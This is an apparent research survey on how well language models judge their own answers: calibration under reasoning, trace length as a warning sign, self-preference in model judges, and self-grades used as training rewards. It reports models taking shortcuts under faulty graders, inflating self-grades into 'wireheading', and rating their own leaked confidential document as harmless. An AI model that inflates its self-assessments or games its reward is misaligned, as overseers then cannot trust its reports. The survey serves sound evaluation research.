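The same model can rate its answers much better when it reasons differently. Two results show this without comparing separately trained models, which may differ in more than their reasoning. Qwen3 can answer with or without extended reasoning, and it was much better calibrated with it. Yoon and colleagues also gave ordinary models three examples of another model's reasoning to imitate. With these examples, GLM-4's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while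 its accuracy hardly changed.

To find out which parts of a trace matter, the researchers removed them one at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and had the model rate its answers again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Trace | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
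| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternatives mattered much more than reasoning explicitly about confidence, which added little. When the trace led straight to the answer, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) was slightly worse than with no trace, as one would expect if a one-sided argument makes a model more confident without making it more accurate.

It is odd that AUROC rose when the hedges were removed. Yoon and colleagues found that the model then gave almost only two ratings, 95% and 65%, and that the lower one usually went to wrong answers, which may explain the rise. The editing may also have contributed, because GPT-4.1 did it and probably knew many of the answers, so its rewording could have differed between right and wrong ones.

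### Which kind of reasoning, and how much

The two studies' results conflict most directly on distillation. R1-Distill-Qwen was trained on reasoning traces from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, yet its AUROC was higher than ordinary Qwen's on all six question sets. Training on a larger model's reasoning therefore doesn't always make ratings less informative.

The kind of reasoning may explain the difference. Sha and colleagues blame deterministic traces, and Yoon and colleagues found that ratings got worse when they made a trace linear. Both results would make sense if reasoning helps when it explores alternatives but not when it heads straight for one answer.

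The findings about size are compatible too. Yoon and colleagues found that larger models gained more from reasoning than smaller ones. A larger model could gain more and still be no better than a smaller one at spotting its own errors, if it was worse without reasoning.

The benefit also seems to depend on the model actually reasoning, not only on its training. Barkan and colleagues found that reasoning models forecast success no better than other models when hidden reasoning was switched off, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey.

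More reasoning can make the ratings worse. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of leading models from early 2025. Greater effort raised the calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini by seven percentage points and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by two. The models became especially overconfident about wrong answers. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that longer reasoning raised small models' confidence more than their accuracy on problems designed to mislead them.

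Researchers often cite *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) for the same conclusion, but that study measured how well Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess whether experts had given statements from climate reports low, medium, high or very high confidence. With longer reasoning, the model overestimated the experts' confidence more. This doesn't show that it became too confident in its own answers.

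*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) seems to contradict these results, because it found that longer traces went with lower confidence and better calibration on tasks with several solutions. But the models in that study decided how long to reason, so harder tasks may have both lengthened their traces and lowered their confidence. Mei and colleagues set the reasoning effort themselves, which is a better test of its effect. Yoon and colleagues also forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their traces, but this didn't reliably improve calibration.

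Rating an answer again after a critical review of the reasoning sometimes helps. Mei and colleagues had a model search a finished reasoning trace for flaws and then rate the original answer again, without changing it. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Whether reasoning helps depends on the measure as well as the method. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that training models to reason made their stated confidence better calibrated on reasoning tasks, but also made them much less likely to reply "I don't know" to factual questions. A model's ratings can therefore improve even as it attempts more questions that it should decline.

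### The length of the trace as a warning sign

If models reason longer when they are uncertain, a long trace is a reason to doubt the answer. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten question sets, using models derived from Qwen2.5. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of that of stated confidence.

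The two signals overlap only partly, so combining them helps. Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale and added them. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $\ell$ the length of the trace, the score is

$$S = \frac{c - \bar c}{\sigma_c} - \frac{\ell - \bar \ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\bar c$ and $\bar\ell$ are averages over the question set and $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_\ell$ are standard deviations. For the models with 32 billion parameters, this score beat both of its parts in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and question set. It needs no answer key, but it does need a batch of answers from which to calculate the averages.

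Long traces tend to contain many "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" where the text could easily have continued differently. On trivia questions, counting "maybe" in one model's traces gave an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.810 for total length. The researchers chose "maybe" from 50 candidates because it did best, which slightly inflates its score.

Reasoning length could also just reflect how hard a question is. Devic and colleagues therefore compared mathematics problems of similar difficulty, and both length and stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance. However, GPT-4o assigned the difficulty levels, and problems it rated equally hard could still differ in difficulty for the model being tested.

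Their claim that length becomes informative only after reasoning training is doubtful. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems and found nearly the same average AUROC for length in reasoning models (0.872) and ordinary ones (0.878). On factual questions, ordinary models' answers may vary too little in length for length to be informative. In the same study, the AUROC for length fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on question sets other than the one used to fit it.

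The length of a reasoning trace is also weak evidence of whether any single answer is right. In *U-Space* (2026), the median trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the question set, but the two ranges of lengths overlapped heavily.

Sometimes the time a model takes to answer is a much better warning of error than its rating. *Darmok* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a system that combines several models to solve cryptic crosswords. The system finished faster than every human competitor at the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a clue within 90 seconds, it was right 98.6% of the time. Chatterjee then reran 200 clues on which Gemini had run out of time, allowing it up to three minutes for each. Only 21 of the 55 answers that took longer than 90 seconds were right, yet the median confidence was 99.

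These clues had already proved difficult, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But the ratings alone would have given a reader almost no warning. Claude Fable 5, however, got 11 of its 12 slow answers right, so a time limit that suits one model can be wrong for another. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) also describes trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

Devic and colleagues also report a result that fits the trade-off study better than their own main finding. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using two versions of a common reinforcement learning method. After training, length was a slightly better signal, but stated confidence was a worse one on all ten question sets. The average AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.569 with one version and to 0.559 with the other. The trained model's correct trivia answers still had a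 median length of only about 600 to 900 characters, so it probably had little room to explore alternatives.

### Confidence that settles too early

A model may settle on its answer near the beginning of a long trace and spend the rest of the text justifying it. A rating given afterward may therefore depend on less of the trace than it seems to.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, created this situation deliberately in small Qwen models, in three ways:

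1. The prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was the correct one.
2. Training questions contained a hidden clue. In mathematics, for example, the question's number was the answer.
3. During training, a faulty grader also accepted certain wrong answers, such as any number divisible by five.

The researchers counted a trace as a shortcut if its answer passed with the hint or the faulty grader but failed without it. They then measured the model's confidence after each step of the trace. Confidence was typically high from early on in shortcuts, whereas it rose gradually in honest solutions.

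This pattern was visible in the model's output probabilities but not reliably in its ratings. One of the methods cut the trace off after each step and measured the entropy of the probabilities over possible answers,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a),$$

which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability. The table shows how well early confidence, measured in two ways, separated shortcuts from honest solutions (AUROC):

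| Task | Confidence measured by | Professor's hint | Hidden clue | Faulty grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| | Entropy | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Code | Stated number | 0.330 | 0.588 | 0.540 |
| | Entropy | 0.637 | 0.774 | 0.773 |

Asking these models partway through a trace how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have already settled on an answer. The experiment doesn't show how often models settle early in ordinary use, because the researchers supplied the shortcuts. Early confidence also doesn't prove that a model used a shortcut, since a model can have good reason to be confident in an easy answer from the start.

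*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) found that uncertainty falls along both correct and incorrect reasoning traces, so growing certainty is not a sign that the reasoning is sound. However, the way uncertainty falls differs between the two, and this difference helps predict whether the answer is correct.

### Does asking for a rating change the answer?

If asking for a rating made a model's answers better or worse, rated answers would not be representative of the answers it gives when not asked for one. Direct tests so far have found that asking has almost no effect on the answers.

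Chatterjee gave 463 crossword clues to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, with and without asking for their confidence. On clues that a model finished both ways, Gemini's accuracy was identical and Claude's differed by about half a percentage point. Gemini gave the same answer both ways 98.4% of the time and Claude 95.9%, close to the 99.7% and 96.7% that Chatterjee found when repeating a prompt unchanged. But Gemini got most of the clues it finished in time right, which left little room for the request to change anything.

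Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their 30 open-weight models and eight tasks with fixed options. Asking for confidence did not change accuracy. It slightly shifted the token probabilities of base models but had no significant effect on those of instruction-tuned models. The effect may be different in conversation, since stating confidence made models easier to talk out of their answers in most of the combinations tested for persuasion.

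Asking for an explanation had a larger effect. When Chatterjee's prompt asked for only an answer and a rating, with no account of the wordplay and no solving advice, Gemini ran out of time less often, but the share of its submitted answers that were right fell from 98.5% to 90.1%. Some of this fall came from clues it would otherwise have left unanswered. Confident errors nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.9% for Gemini and from 2.4% to 4.3% for Claude. Chatterjee interprets this to mean that a model that must explain its answer keeps searching when it can't find an explanation, instead of submitting a guess.

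Asking a model to rethink its answer is riskier than asking it to rate the answer. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested older models and found that, when prompted to rethink, they abandoned correct answers so often that accuracy fell. The answers they kept were more likely to be right, so the second attempt was more useful for checking the first answer than for replacing it.

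## Do models grade their own work too kindly?

A model can overrate its own work in at least three ways. Suppose it writes a short program that contains a bug and rates the program 9 out of 10. This may be ordinary overconfidence, where the model missed the bug and would have missed it in anyone's program. The model may also rate its program above another model's program with the same fault, which researchers call self-preference. Or it may give a 9 only because the conversation shows that it has just written the program, and give a 5 when someone pastes the same program into a new conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this last kind of leniency and is named after it.

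A high self-grade doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, prefers its own outputs, or has a self-attribution bias. Researchers need an answer key to measure overconfidence, other outputs of equal quality to measure self-preference, and the same output shown to a model in two ways to measure self-attribution bias.

### Recognising and favouring one's own text

In an influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. Each model then acted as a judge, the usual name for a model that evaluates text. It chose the better of two unlabelled summaries of the same article, one of them its own. In a separate test, it tried to identify the one it had written. When the summaries swapped places, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices and GPT-4 reversed 25%, so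 the researchers averaged the results over both orders.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all favoured their own summaries. Human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a much smaller advantage than GPT-4 gave itself. GPT-4 also identified its own summary in 73.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

To test whether models favour their own text because they recognise it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. The researchers took this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, though they accepted that a correlation can't prove it.

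A simpler explanation is that a model answers both questions from a single impression, such as which summary looks better, so any training that changed this impression would change both answers. Models that the researchers trained on unrelated tasks, such as judging length or counting vowels, fell on the same line, which also fits this explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues in which this seems to have happened. When asked to pick out their own answers, models picked the ones they thought best.

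### Better answers or biased judges?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals ought to prefer its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for this with "gold" judgments, the combined verdicts of three other models. If a judge says that its own answers win a share $w$ of comparisons and the gold judgments say $w^*$, its bias is

$$w - w^*.$$

Qwen2.5 72B, for instance, rated its own answers above Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time. The gold judgments favoured Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated them. A difference this small may mean nothing, because the gold judgments agreed with human readers on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

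Small models seemed far more biased, but a model can also get a high bias score because it can't tell good answers from bad. Against the same opponent, the measured bias was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. If 5% of the smaller model's answers deserved to win and it chose winners at random, it would choose its own answers 50% of the time. Its measured bias would be 45 points even though it had no preference for its own answers.

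The same problem affects tests with an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between a right and a wrong answer to mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they tended to make this mistake more often. Some of these mistakes may not be favouritism, though, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution even when another model wrote the wrong one.

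Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s$ is the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer when the alternative is right, the remaining self-preference is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer}).$$

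On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers 34%, so self-preference could explain only the 20-point difference. Across 37,448 comparisons, inability to judge the question accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 rated its own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points lower than other models' inferior summaries. But these figures rest on only 59 and 104 cases, and GPT-5 determined which summaries were inferior.

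Despite the high average, the reduction also varied between models. The average reduction of 99% on mathematics includes models whose preference reversed, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B kept a 23-point preference for its own wrong answers. Some of the remaining preference could come from repeated mistakes, because a judge that works through the problem again may arrive at its own wrong answer rather than another model's. But when Roytburg and colleagues used only wrong answers that matched the judge's own, the results were similar, though noisier, so repeated mistakes probably don't explain all of it.

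### One answer, ranked by its author and by outsiders

Another way to hold quality constant is to compare what different judges think of the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Every model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who had written them. If judge $k$ gives an answer rank $r_k$, with 1 the best, and model $j$ wrote it, the self-preference is

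$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j.$$

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The ranks below follow from the average ranks and win rates that Ansari and colleagues report. The last column compares the judges' marks on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Model | Rank it gave itself | Rank others gave it | Difference in rank | Difference in marks |
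|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time. The other judges ranked that answer about second, so the difference between its ranking and theirs could hardly have exceeded 1, and the table isn't evidence that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition. It probably marks every answer strictly. A model's low marks for its own answers therefore can't be read as modesty without knowing how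 it marks other models' answers.

The preference hardly changed when the judges ranked answers without a list of criteria (1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions). In simulated conversations with patients, it was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on their length.

This design controls for differences in quality but not in standards. If a model's standard for a good medical answer includes citing guidelines, it will cite them and reward answers that do. If it wrongly treats a certain drug as the best treatment, it will recommend the drug and then rate that recommendation highly. In both cases it would rank its own answer higher than outsiders do, but not because the answer is its own. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether the models or the outsiders were closer to the truth.

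### Checklist items with known verdicts

Some requirements leave no room for differences in taste, such as an instruction to write without commas. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, along with 5,685 tests of computer code. A judge decided whether each output met each requirement. For the requirements that an output really failed, the researchers computed

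$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of own failures that the judge passed}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passed}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the result was statistically reliable for only two, Gemma 3 27B (1.08) and Qwen 3 235B (1.30). GPT-5's ratio was higher, at 1.47, but its confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

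The results for code were much more striking. GPT-5's ratio was 20, compared with 6 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 judged 97% of all the code tests correctly, so it passed very few of other models' failures, and dividing by a small share gives a large ratio. For example, a model that passed 20% of its own failures and 1% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

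Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures might simply be harder to spot because it writes better code. They grouped the outputs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the group that was easiest to judge. General difficulty therefore can't fully explain the ratio, but a misunderstanding specific to GPT-5 might. A model that misreads a problem will write code to fit its misreading, then check the code against the same misreading. The ratio counts this overconfidence as self-preference.

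The researchers also used medical conversations with more subjective criteria, comparing each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five models. After they adjusted for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. Differences of this size could change the order of leading models in a ranking.

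### Length, familiarity and recognition

Judges favour longer answers. In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. But if all judges favour length equally, length can't explain why a model ranks its own answer higher than other judges do. It could if each judge preferred answers of the length it usually writes, but the evidence linking length to self-preference is mixed. Models favoured their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual for them, but in the patient conversations they favoured the longer ones more.

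Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A model gives high token probabilities to text in its own style, and it may rate that text higher as a result. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the answers of two competing models in the same style. The bias of a small Llama model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points, and that of a larger one from 3.3 to 1.4. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to a text's length, or to the judge's ability to recognise its own work, than to how predictable the text was for the judge.

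Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models each choose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ideas. The models then rated their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7, and seven of them gave their own selections higher marks on average. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, the difference was 0.003 points excluding two judges that gave nearly every selection the same marks, and 0.18 points including them.

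Each model's choices were distinctive enough that a simple program could identify the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity is not a major cause of self-preference, since a model's own choices should have been the most familiar to it. That conclusion is too strong because the models had written none of the sentences, so the experiment couldn't test whether familiar wording makes text seem better. If anything, the lack of bias in this experiment suggests that wording matters.

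Self-recognition can explain why models rate their own work too kindly only if they can recognise that work, and many can't do so reliably. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models did little better than chance at naming which of ten models had written a text, and most rarely said that any text was theirs. Similarly, when GPT-4 saw one summary at a time in the summary experiment, it put the chance that it was the author at 20% or less on average for every source, including itself.

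Models have recognised their own text more successfully in other tests. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that the assistant-trained version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own text, while the base version did poorly. Steering could make the model claim or deny authorship. Recognition therefore depends on the model and the test, but self-preference doesn't seem to require it. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. A judge that favoured answers because it had written them should have favoured them at least as much once it could see its name on them.

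### When the conversation shows whose work it is

Self-attribution bias is easier to isolate than self-preference, because the work itself stays the same. Khullar and colleagues had models write patches (changes to existing code) for real software problems and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. The ratings came in three ways:

1. A user shows the patch to the model in a new conversation.
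2. The model writes the patch and rates it in the same response.
3. The patch appears in the conversation as the model's previous response, and the user then asks for a rating.

They compared the ratings with the results of the software's own tests. In a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response and to 0.92 when it rated its previous response. The bias mainly raised the ratings of faulty patches, where a high rating does the most harm. The 0.99 is surprisingly high, since Kaddour and colleagues found AUROCs below 0.65 when models reviewed finished software tasks. These patches may have been unusually easy to judge, so the size of the drop may be different for other work.

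In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked a confidential document and then rated the risk of the leak at 0 out of 10, but rated the same leak at 9 or 10 in a new conversation. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The layout of the conversation wasn't enough to cause the drop. The AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when patches written by another model appeared as the judge's own previous response. Something about the text must matter as well as its position, but nobody has yet identified what. A developer who tests a model's self-checks on a fixed set of examples could miss the problem, because it appears mostly when the model wrote the work itself.

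Telling the model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a new conversation and described them as the model's own, as another model's, or without naming an author. Average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

Chae and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their second experiment, they labelled selections of story ideas "your own selection" or "another language model", regardless of their actual source. The label shifted marks by 0.43 points, while actual authorship shifted them by only 0.02. All ten judges favoured work labelled as their own. Some, such as Claude Opus 4.7, raised their marks for work labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its marks for work labelled as another model's.

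The two results are closer than they look, since a shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 7% of the range and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Chae and colleagues also tested research proposals, where the label raised the overall mark by 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10 and slightly lowered the mark for feasibility. Labels probably have a small effect on a model's ratings, most visible in matters of taste, but having just done the work can affect them much more.

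### Debates that both sides expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so these chances should average 50%, and a higher average shows overconfidence regardless of who deserved to win. The stated chances averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least 75%.

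Self-preference can't be the whole explanation. When a model debated a copy of itself, both sides had the same writing style and abilities, yet average confidence in winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Some of the rise may have occurred because each side stated its confidence after its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech in that round, so it had always just read its own best arguments. The prompts also assigned each model a position to defend, and the models may have given high numbers as part of playing an advocate. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier. College debaters in an older study were also overconfident, at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

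### Models that underrate themselves

Not every model grades its own work too kindly. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71 on the medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues used, so it passed its own failures less often than unrelated models' failures. Khullar and colleagues presented ten models with essays as if the models had written them, though they hadn't, and seven judged the essays to be more harmful than before.

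Recent reports describe Claude Opus 5 underrating its own work. *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests in which coding agents rebuilt programs from the finished software and its documentation, then rated their results from 0 to 100. Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than ten points. It gave itself 86 for each of two attempts that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself, sometimes rating itself in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%. The older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had overrated themselves by about 20% on average.

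This is weaker evidence of modesty than it seems, because Opus 5 scored 96.8% on average and so had almost no room to overrate most of its work. A model that always gave itself 86 would underrate nearly every attempt and badly overrate the few that failed. Something similar happened with the source code of the programming language PHP, where both models rated their attempts around 70, but the attempts scored 7% and 14.5%.

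Another problem with the comparison with Opus 4.8 is that the questions differed. The older models rated themselves at the end of the same response, from their "own sense of effort", while Opus 5 received a separate message asking how well it had done. One reader of the post noted that asking this afterwards may suggest that the work wasn't very good. Opus 5 also didn't underrate itself everywhere. Anthropic found that it sometimes stated answers confidently when it was unsure of them, and in the medical study it ranked its own answers first almost every time.

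### A new conversation or another grader

Having the model rate its work in a new conversation is an easy remedy for self-attribution bias, because nothing there shows that the model has just done the work. Developers may prefer to ask for the rating in a follow-up question, which is simpler and can reuse computation from the original conversation. For Khullar and colleagues' patches, asking this way reduced the AUROC by 0.07.

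Grading in a new conversation does not prevent self-preference. The judges in the medical study saw unlabelled answers in new conversations and still favoured their own. To avoid this, the grader has to be a different model, preferably from another developer, because a model can also overrate others from the same developer. Gemma 3 27B, for example, overrated the much smaller Gemma 3 4B by 4.4 points on the medical conversations. Using several graders also helps. When Pombal and colleagues replaced single judges with the majority vote of five models from different families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, but some bias remained. The choice of grader matters even more when a developer uses the grades as rewards in training.

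Neither remedy removes errors shared by the model that wrote the answer and the model that grades it. On mathematics problems that Qwen2.5 72B had got wrong, it still gave other models' wrong answers an average probability of 34%, even though the right answer was next to them. Models of similar ability also tend to fail on the same questions, and the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested were too optimistic about many of the same software tasks.

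Model graders can share preferences as well as mistakes. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some graders gave high marks to long medical answers even after the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions. A panel of such graders could agree and still be wrong. Where possible, a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, such as running the code a model wrote, can catch errors that every grader would miss.

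## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own score?

A self-grade that is too high does little harm if nobody acts on it. Inflated grades matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many answers, each gets a numerical reward, and training makes answers like the highest-rewarded ones more likely. The rewards usually come from answer keys, software tests or human judges, which are expensive and don't exist for problems nobody has solved. A model's own score would cost almost nothing, but using it as the reward also trains the model to give high scores.

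### The self-grade as the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the simplest case. A model answers, gives its answer a grade between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. They call grade inflation in this situation "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of looking for food. Their argument that inflation pays has four steps:

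1. The model can always award itself full marks, which earns a reward of 1.
2. Its work is sometimes flawed, so honest grades average at most $r$, which is below 1.
3. Suppose each round's reward is worth a little less than the one before, by a factor $\gamma$. Full marks in every round are then worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no strategy can earn more.
4. One honest grade followed by full marks ever after is worth at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

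The difference is at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r,$$

which is always positive. Even a model that is right 95% of the time loses 0.05 points on average whenever it grades honestly.

This proves that honest grading gets less reward than giving full marks, but not that the answers must get worse. A good summary gets the same reward as nonsense if the model gives both full marks. The reward then no longer depends on quality, so any change in the answers is a side effect of the training.

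To see what happens in practice, Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

- **External reward:** the model answers, and its reward is the true score.
- **Ignored grade:** the model answers and grades itself, but its reward is still the true score.
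- **Self-grade as reward:** the model answers and grades itself, and the grade is its reward.

The effect was largest on summaries. When Llama's reward was its own grade, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under external reward, its accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation (the average grade minus the average accuracy) was about 0.92 with the self-grade as reward, and still about 0.55 when the training ignored the grade.

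The 0.55 probably overstates the model's ordinary overconfidence. "Accuracy" here is ROUGE, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, and even a good summary can share few of them. If a decent summary had a ROUGE score of 0.20, a grade of 0.75 would count as heavy inflation. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is the better estimate of the reward's effect. The gap in accuracy between 0.20 and 0.05 doesn't have this problem, because both figures are ROUGE scores.

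Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks encourage inflation, since inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews. But inflation can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the reviews right and always gives itself full marks has an inflation of exactly 0.20, so the difference in inflation between tasks may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are.

Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades. This fits the argument, because a model that gives itself full marks loses nothing by also answering correctly. A reader pointed out in a comment on the paper's forum post that Llama's arithmetic also seemed to improve near the end of its run. The researchers replied that the rise was within wide error bands.

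According to the same post, score inflation isn't a huge concern at present, because developers usually filter self-evaluations before training on them. Its larger concern is future models that learn continuously without supervision. Ignoring a model's grade of its own answer doesn't teach it to grade accurately. That would take a reward that checks the model's confidence against the true answer.

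### Rewards from certainty and agreement

Much of the research on training without answer keys uses rewards other than the model's rating of its own answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) divides these rewards into two groups: certainty rewards, which are computed from token probabilities, and agreement rewards, which are computed by comparing several answers to the same question. As with self-ratings, a model can increase either reward by becoming more certain or more consistent without becoming more accurate.

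*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced a certainty reward called Intuitor. At each token, it measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal for every word in its vocabulary. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the reward is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities, $U$ gives every token the same probability, $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The reward is high when the model puts nearly all the probability on a few tokens.

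The best-known agreement reward comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. For each question, the model gives 64 answers, and software finds the most common one. Every answer that matches it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. The researchers trained models on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers, and reported large gains in accuracy (in %):

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | MATH-500, before | MATH-500, after |
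|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 | 24.0 | 55.8 | 83.2 |
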